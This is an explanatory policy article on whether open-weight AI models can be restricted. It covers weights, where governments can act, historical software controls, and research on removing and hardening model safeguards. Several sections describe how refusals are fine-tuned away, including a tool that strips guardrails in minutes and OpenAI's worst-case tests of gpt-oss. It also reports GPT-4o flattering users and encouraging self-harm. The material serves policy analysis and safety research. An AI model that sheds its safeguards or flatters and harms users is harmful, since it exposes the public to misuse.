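# Can open-source AI tools be restricted, and are closed frontier models easier to control?

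## What is an open AI model, and what would it mean to restrict one?

AI companies offer their models to the public in two main ways. Some, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the model as files that anyone can download, copy and run. Others keep the files on servers they control and let customers use the model over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. Governments worry that both kinds could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and many people in AI policy think governments can restrict only the second kind.

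At its strongest, their argument is that anyone can copy a published file almost for free, without the developer's permission. A government that changed its mind about a model would have to find every copy, including those abroad and on machines with no internet connection. It would also have to fight the people who depend on those copies, who are numerous and well organised. When US officials considered limits on Chinese models in July 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open release. A closed model has one known owner, whom officials can contact directly. The US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, and Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer in the world.

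The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model on releasing it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wrote that month that nobody can withdraw a model once it is out. The two camps agree that release is irreversible but disagree about how much that matters. The answer depends partly on details that the word "open" doesn't specify.

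### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a short computer program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program converts a piece of text into numbers, combines these with the weights by multiplying and adding, and calculates a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next in a huge body of text. Nearly everything the model can do comes from the weights; with random ones, the same program would print gibberish. Producing good weights takes a great deal of money and computing power, but anyone with access to them can copy them in the time it takes to download a file.

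An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has roughly 120 billion weights and is downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Not everyone who can download a model can run it, because some models fit on a personal device and others need specialised hardware. Among the ten most downloaded text models examined in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), some were about 400 times the size of others. Running and adapting the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk of misuse lies mainly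 with well-resourced groups, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read, change and pass on the code. The equivalent for AI would include the training code and an account of the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that developers who release only weights often do not explain how they built or cleaned their dataset. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes openness as a spectrum. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under a licence that permits almost any use. Meta released the weights of Llama but not its training data or training code, and its licence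 forbids certain uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama was used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Anyone who has a model's weights can use or change it without the training data, so withholding the data protects nobody. But the weights alone are not enough to train the next model from scratch. The volunteers and companies who support open models can copy and defend existing ones, but they depend on the few firms that can afford to train better ones. Nobel and colleagues see this dependence as a real difference from earlier open-source software, where openness grew out of a decentralised community and programmers could publish the code they wrote.

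A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and customers reach it through a chat page or through an interface that lets their own programs send it requests. Claude is closed and hosted. Open-weight models can also be hosted. For example, a company can download Kimi K3 and run it for paying customers who lack the hardware, and that company can then see requests and refuse them.

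Developers of both kinds build safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some safeguards are in the weights. For instance, the developer trains the model to refuse requests for working malware. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that checks each request and answer, or staff who can close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the filter out, and has no account to close. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work. It is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. A health company might fine-tune a model on medical records so that it suggests diagnoses. Someone else might fine-tune the same weights on examples of obedient answers to harmful requests until the model stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that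 thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

The same paper compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but every copy of the old one would still have worked.

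"Open AI tools" include more than the open-weight models that developers publish. They also include modified models such as WormGPT, which is built on an older open model called GPT-J and which criminals use to write malware and phishing emails. Agent software is included too. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, defines an agent in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) as a program that is built around a model and pursues a goal, often by running other software and acting on the results. Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, contains no weights, so a law about weights would not apply to it. Its users can connect it to an open model or a closed one. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in July 2025, and cite nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects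 on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024.

### Where a government can act

Several parties are involved between the manufacture of the chips and a user's request to the model. A government can give someone orders at five points in that process.

| Point of control | Who can receive an order | What the order might require |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers, resellers, cloud companies that rent chips out | Turn away certain buyers, or obtain a licence first |
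| Training | The developer, and the cloud company whose computers it rents | Report large training runs, keep dangerous material out of the training data |
| Release | The developer | Test the model before publishing it, or keep the weights private |
| Hosting and distribution | Download sites such as Hugging Face, and companies that run models for customers | Take files down, check who customers are, block harmful requests |
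| Use | Companies that build products on a model, and the people who use them | Avoid a particular model, require human approval for risky actions, face prosecution for harm |

With a closed model, one company usually handles training, release and hosting, so one letter to that company can cover all three. Open weights, as Buytaert puts it, "unbundle control". One organisation trains the model, another distributes it, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth builds it into a product, perhaps in four different countries.

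The rows differ widely in reach. An order about chips affects a developer before any model exists, and applies equally whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. Orders about training and release bind only developers under the government's own law, so the US government can instruct Meta but not the Chinese companies behind the leading open models. Weights released in one country are in practice available everywhere, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint research agenda, accordingly treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. Release is also the last point at which the developer has a choice because, as Tse and colleagues note, a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. Rules about release can amount to a ban without explicitly imposing one. California's SB 1047, which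 the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required monitoring and other duties after release that, in the judgement of Nobel and colleagues, no developer of an open-weight frontier model could have met.

After release, the companies in the fourth row still have some power. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on a law-and-economics site, argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse, though they can act only on their own servers. At the point of use, an order's effect depends heavily on which users it addresses. Amodei opposed forbidding US businesses to use Chinese open-weight models, partly because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. For some harms, product builders are a more promising target. A coding agent may produce a command that deletes a database, but whichever model it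 uses, whether the command runs depends on the permissions that the builder and the database's owner have set.

Export controls can operate at several of these points. They require a government licence before anyone sends a listed item, program or technology to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for products with both civilian and military uses, and it can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. A transfer can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague from India who is there on a work visa, US law treats that as an export to India, called a "deemed export". The department normally changes its requirements by publishing a general rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular transfer now needs a licence.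 The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered deemed exports as well, because it applied to any foreign person inside or outside the country (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Suppliers also need a licence before they send controlled goods or technology to the foreign organisations named on the Entity List.

### What would count as success

People who say that restrictions on open models "don't work" often mean that somebody, somewhere, will still have the file. That is one standard among several, and the hardest to meet. A restriction could work in any of five senses:

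1. It prevents access. The people it targets cannot get the capability at all.
2. It delays access. They get it, but later, and others can use the interval to prepare.
3. It raises the cost. They need more money, hardware or expertise than before.
4. It reduces casual misuse. A determined person carries on, but someone who would have typed a harmful request into a phone app does not go and learn fine-tuning.
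5. It makes offenders punishable. Prosecutors have a charge to bring, even if nothing stopped the act beforehand.

A single measure can fail by one standard and do well by another. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the evidence suggests that US controls on advanced chips limited the computing power of Chinese companies, but DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. The controls failed as prevention, though they may have succeeded in raising costs. Whether they also gained time is a separate question.

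Which standard matters most depends on the harm. In cybersecurity, delay is useful because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. Hedlin reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in this field, so keeping a capability closed may delay its spread by months but probably not years. Delay looks less useful in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while even the best defence would take years to put in place. If he is right, neither a half-year delay nor deterring casual users would help much, since one determined group would be enough to cause a pandemic. For fraud or harassment, the total number of incidents matters most, so the third and fourth standards could justify a rule even if any competent programmer can get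 round it.

Writers at Just Security, a US law and policy forum, object that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home and would force developers to check who their users are, ending the open access that defines such models. Such a restriction might meet several of the five standards by turning open models into closed ones.

All five standards need a baseline. The usual one is marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Buytaert applies it to the most drastic step, blocking a release altogether. Under his test, a government should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model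 was that dangerous, but he expected one to be eventually. The second condition is harder for a government acting alone to meet. If a ban only moves downloads from an American site to a Chinese one, the same people can still get the model just as quickly, and the ban at most makes some of them punishable.

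## What can still be controlled after a model's weights are published?

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a closed model can change, limit or withdraw it, and can find out who is using it and for what. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this with the copies people download.

A provider can monitor the use of a hosted model because requests pass through its machines, but it can't see what people do with a private copy. It can also limit how many answers an account gets per hour, which would stop one customer from generating fifty thousand phishing emails in an afternoon. A private copy is limited only by the speed of its hardware. Closing an account works only if the customer can't get the same model elsewhere. Safeguard updates reach every customer of a hosted model at once, whether or not they want them. Users of an open model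 choose whether to update, and those misusing it have the least reason to. A provider can withdraw a hosted model by switching off its servers, but this doesn't affect copies on other people's disks.

All five controls depend on the provider holding the only copy of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives the example of fine-tuning, which some providers of closed models sell as a service. Researchers have used one such service to undo a closed model's refusals. The provider can detect that kind of abuse and cut the customer off, but when somebody does the same to a downloaded model, its developer probably never finds out.

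A little control remains. If the main download site drops a model, fewer people will find it. Developers may also be able to recognise their own model. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that a developer can build into the weights, and statistical tests of whether two models come from separate training runs. These could help enforce a licence or support a prosecution. But many of the tests need the suspect weights, so an investigator has to obtain the copy first. Watermarks that are hard to remove also tend to be easier to notice.

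Because release is irreversible, a publisher has to judge a model's risks correctly beforehand. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang adds that government bodies have recognised limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

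### How easily the refusals come off

A model's trained refusals are part of its published weights, but they have become easy to remove. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the safety research group Alice published an investigation of a free tool that removes them. According to the law firm Akerman, the tool worked on models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, among others, in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) lists Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 among the models that afterwards responded to requests about biological weapons and credit-card malware. Those responses weren't necessarily correct or useful, so the investigation is better evidence that refusals can be removed than that the altered models are dangerous.

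The creator of the safeguard-removal tool says people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. Even if these figures are inflated, someone who won't spend ten minutes removing safeguards can download a model from someone who already has. Trained refusals on open models therefore discourage casual misuse less than the work of removing them would suggest, and WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes that work becoming far more accessible within a few months.

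In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem was limited to a few badly protected models. They tried nine ways of tampering with each of 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters (weights), searching for the settings that did the most damage. A separate grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for models that complied and gave specific, convincing answers. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities poses little threat. After tampering, every model scored above 0.74. In smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.86 or higher.

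Fine-tuning on harmless material also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapts an open model for customer service may therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

If a model's refusals won't last, a safety test of the published version doesn't measure the risk from copies without them. Toh and Jain argue that a developer's results don't carry over to modified copies, which nobody is required to test before use. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to address this by making and testing dangerous copies itself.

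In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods first to eliminate the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

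Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 on one by a single point and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. On hacking tests, the extra training made little difference, every version scored below o3, and none of the models completed the task in simulated computer networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High", and OpenAI published the weights.

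This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download, because Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same treatment. It may also have understated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited and a real attacker might build better software around the model. They also acknowledge that if each release is compared only with existing models, a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any single developer having taken a large step.

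Casper and colleagues know of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The gpt-oss finding also applies to only one model in mid-2025, and much larger open models have appeared since.

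### Who can run the largest models

Size is a practical obstacle that remains after release. To answer at a useful speed, a computer normally keeps all of a model's weights in fast memory, and anyone can work out how much that takes:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Users can compress a model by rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. The last column below shows the number of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models in data centres, assuming each has 80 GB of memory.

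| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | None; a laptop will do |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Kimi K3 needs at least eighteen accelerators to hold its weights alone (1,400 / 80 = 17.5). It also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Eighteen accelerators are too many for a household, though not for a university, a medium-sized company or a state's hacking unit. Cheaper memory could hold the weights too, but the model would then run very slowly.

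Most people who want to use the largest open models will therefore go through a host, a business with an address and payment records. Writing in CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism, Hadley proposes extending legal obligations along the supply chain to these hosts. This would reach a person with only a laptop and a credit card, who for now can't run Kimi K3 any other way, but not a group with its own machines or a host in a country that ignores the rules.

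That dependence is likely to weaken. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fit on nine accelerators. Compression alone won't bring it to a laptop, since even at 1 bit per parameter the weights would fill 350 GB. Smaller successors are a greater threat. A 4 GB model at 4 bits per parameter would have to match Kimi K3 with 350 times fewer parameters. Developers could get there in several steps, and a dangerous ability may not need all of Kimi K3's general skill. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level. Once such a model exists, people could run it on their own computers, with no host to regulate.

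### Safeguards meant to survive release

The remaining option is to give the weights protection that is harder to undo than an ordinary refusal. Researchers have tried hardening models after training, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and storing that material in a part of the model they can delete.

In a typical version of **tamper-resistant training**, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. The designers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). But according to Casper and colleagues, the best models withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

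Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three models and attacked the 21 resulting models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. One method, TAR, had looked partly successful in an earlier version published by its designers. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's score on the general knowledge test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. Two other methods lowered Llama models' scores on that test to below 0.1, and the models still complied with many harmful requests after an attack.

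The methods did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After some tuning, one method cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore help somewhat against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but a determined attacker has no reason to use the weakened attack.

**Data filtering** is meant to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. They used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In the other version, they used a small classifier to re-examine some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering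 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that they had to answer without a list of choices, and they showed no loss of general ability. When O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. But the attacks took only about 17 hours on two accelerators, and nobody knows how the models would fare against an opponent with a month and a rented cluster. Collecting the right text might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, though Casper and colleagues consider that an open question.

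A more basic gap in filtering is that the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool would. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, closed this gap, but no defence they tested withstood supplied passages combined with fine-tuning. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. That is reassuring for single facts but less so for long projects, where knowing what to look for is much of the work.

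OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that removing part of the training text on a hazardous subject isn't enough to keep a model from learning it. The company reused an older filter for hazardous material, which roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. With refusals removed, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Because a model can learn a great deal from half the text, we can't conclude that removing all of it would also have failed.

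O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method works on precise knowledge found in few documents, such as laboratory techniques, but does little about general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey. Hacking is harder to handle this way because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge, and a model that had never read about software flaws would be little help to anyone trying to fix them.

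**Modular training** is meant to keep the useful version as well. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, but the module does most of the learning. In the main experiment, the module learned from every batch of virology text, while the general weights learned from only about half. Each module can be switched on or off, and a layer's output is the sum of the general part and the modules that are on. With four subjects, one training run gives sixteen possible versions of the model.

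The researchers scored each version by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to predict text on a subject equally well, so a score of 1 means the whole run. They began with a tiny model trained on children's stories. With the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, the model scored 0.99 on that topic. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, while a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Neither of the last two scores is close to zero, because general language skill helps on any topic.

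They then trained a model of 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering, and took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models. When they labelled only half the training data, which is closer to what a developer faces with text from the web, modular training worked much better than filtering. Unwanted subjects scored 0.60, against 0.85 with filtering. They think this is because, once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. In further runs with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as the models grew.

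A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories. Filtering alone would require two training runs to produce both versions. However, the evidence that the deletion would hold is weaker than it looks. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens of text on each deleted subject, about 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more text to recover part of what they removed. They tested the models on text prediction instead of practical tasks, ran the largest sizes only once, and don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would blur the separation between the modules and the rest of the model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the underlying technique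 to models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, but it targets unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge of a subject, and it adds the modules after the model's main training.

Amodei mentioned the modular work as potentially promising in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open models. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used it in any production version of Claude and is unsure whether it ever will. Filtering and modular training also have to happen during model development, so neither can help with weights that people have already downloaded. For future open models, the decision to use these methods is mostly up to the Chinese companies that publish the strongest ones.

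## Have governments managed to restrict published software before?

Governments tried to restrict software that anyone could copy long before language models existed. The best-known attempt is the US control of encryption in the 1990s, which people usually cite as proof that such restrictions don't work. The standard account, which Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give in *Sovereign by necessity?*, is accurate but leaves out what the controls achieved while they lasted. In that account, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, industry pressed for change, and by 2000 most of the restrictions were gone.

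### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The US State Department classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys (2⁴⁰). In January 1996, an MIT student used a single $83,000 computer to test more than 830,000 a second, a rate at which it could try them all in 15 days. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

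In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer.

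Other programmers challenged the licensing rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, and at first said the academic paper describing the method needed one too. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit majority held that source code can be speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and applicants couldn't challenge the final decision in court.

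Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department, which had taken over export controls on encryption in 1996, told him that a printed textbook chapter containing such code could be exported freely but that the same chapter in electronic form might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the Constitution protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it.

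The courts in these cases never finally decided whether the government may require a licence for publishing code, though people often remember them as striking down the controls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 decision in order to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein then challenged the new rules and lost in 2003 because the judge found that they didn't affect Bernstein enough to give grounds for a lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court because of the same rule change.

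The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export most mass-market encryption products of any strength after a one-time review. Programmers could post open-source encryption code if they notified the government.

The best evidence of what the controls achieved comes from *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by a National Research Council committee that studied them while they were in force. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from foreigners whose messages US intelligence wanted to read. The committee concluded that they had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software, so most foreign customers went without strong encryption when American companies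 couldn't export it.

Critics pointed to a survey that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But most products available online were separate programs that users had to find, install and trust, and the committee thought few companies would rely on them. The surveyors had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products they listed. Some products were also badly designed, including a British one that accepted a one-character key.

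The export rules also weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape, which made a popular web browser, sold a version with strong encryption in shops but limited the free download to weak encryption because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic users could replace, though the committee expected many not to bother. Some software continued to support weak encryption after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

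The committee attributed only part of the delay to the controls. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy it, so some of the delay probably came from a lack of interest. The controls worked best on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. They did not stop major foreign powers, which US intelligence most wanted to overhear, because those governments wrote their own encryption.

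### Rules on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods and software, and each country controls the listed items under its own export laws. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", meaning programs designed to get past a device's defences and then take its data or make it run someone else's instructions. European companies had been selling spyware of this kind to governments that used it against dissidents. The new controls covered systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, as well as the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They exempted software that was already freely available to the public.

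This exemption protected published tools but not the private exchanges that often come before publication. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone will usually tell the manufacturer privately and include code that shows how to exploit it. If the manufacturer is in another country, sending that report could count as exporting controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the legal difficulties.

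The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted the reporting of security flaws and the response to cyberattacks, and narrowed the part of the rule that covered software for operating intrusion tools. The United States put the revised controls into effect in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

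The narrower rules still gave governments some power over spyware companies. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, which then had to apply separately for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence. Customers could still buy similar products elsewhere, notably from Israel's NSO Group. The controls exposed some sellers to punishment, but there is little sign that they kept spyware from governments that wanted it.

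### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021 a company rather than a government restricted published software. Microsoft had just released fixes for serious flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and tens of thousands of organisations hadn't yet installed them. On 10 March a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code on GitHub that showed how to exploit the flaws, though it needed some changes to work. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours under its rules against active malware and exploits.

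Many security researchers objected because they study such code to test their own systems and to write software that detects attacks. Some suspected that GitHub was protecting its parent company. By then at least ten hacking groups were exploiting the flaws, according to the security company ESET, and other people had kept copies of Jang's code. Removing it may have delayed less skilled attackers for a few days while organisations installed the fixes, but nobody measured whether it did.

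After the dispute, GitHub consulted its users and published a narrower policy in June 2021. The policy explicitly allows code useful for both attack and defence, but lets GitHub restrict material that directly supports an ongoing attack causing technical harm.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed sum into a common pool and receive a secret code. Later they can withdraw the same sum to a new address by proving that they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit was theirs. The program runs on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers that each keep a copy of it. Its developers gave up the ability to change or stop its main components.

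In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use. GitHub took down the source code and suspended the accounts of several developers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy so that students could study it. The Treasury then clarified that people could still publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it.

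The program never stopped running, but the sanctions reduced its use. Its website went offline, and many cryptocurrency businesses refused money that had passed through the program. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses, found that deposits fell by 68% in the following month. North Korean hackers moved to another mixing service, Sinbad, whose operators held customers' money themselves. US authorities seized Sinbad in November 2023. By March 2024 the hackers were using Tornado Cash again, according to the analytics company Elliptic.

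The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that code nobody can change or control isn't property. The Treasury lifted all the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

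That ruling did not end the prosecution of Roman Storm, one of the program's founders. The charges concern how Storm ran the service. They include an allegation, reported in Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, that Storm kept operating it after the sanctions took effect. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on a money-transmitting charge but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), the judge set the retrial on those two counts for 26 April 2027 and had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. The two charges carry up to 40 years in prison.

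The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, told the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. That probably overstates the risk, since prosecutors accuse Storm of running a business as well as writing software. Developers still can't be sure what conduct a court would consider criminal. In February 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions.

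### How the four cases compare

None of the four restrictions prevented determined people from getting the software. They differ on the other four standards.

| Standard | Encryption controls | Intrusion-software rules | GitHub's removal | Tornado Cash sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed access | Yes, for users of mass-market software | No clear evidence | Perhaps by a few days | No; the program kept running |
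| Raised the cost | Yes; users had to find separate programs | Yes, for some sellers | Slightly | Yes; many businesses refused the money |
| Reduced casual use | Yes | Not their aim | Probably | Yes, at least at first |
| Made offenders punishable | Yes, though prosecutors never charged Zimmermann | Yes | No, beyond GitHub's own penalties | Yes, until the Treasury lifted them |

When the restrictions had an effect, it was mostly because companies had something to lose. Netscape needed export permission, cryptocurrency exchanges feared penalties, and Hacking Team needed a licence to sell abroad. Similar pressure on download sites, hosts and app makers could make an open-weight model less convenient to use, but it wouldn't remove existing copies.

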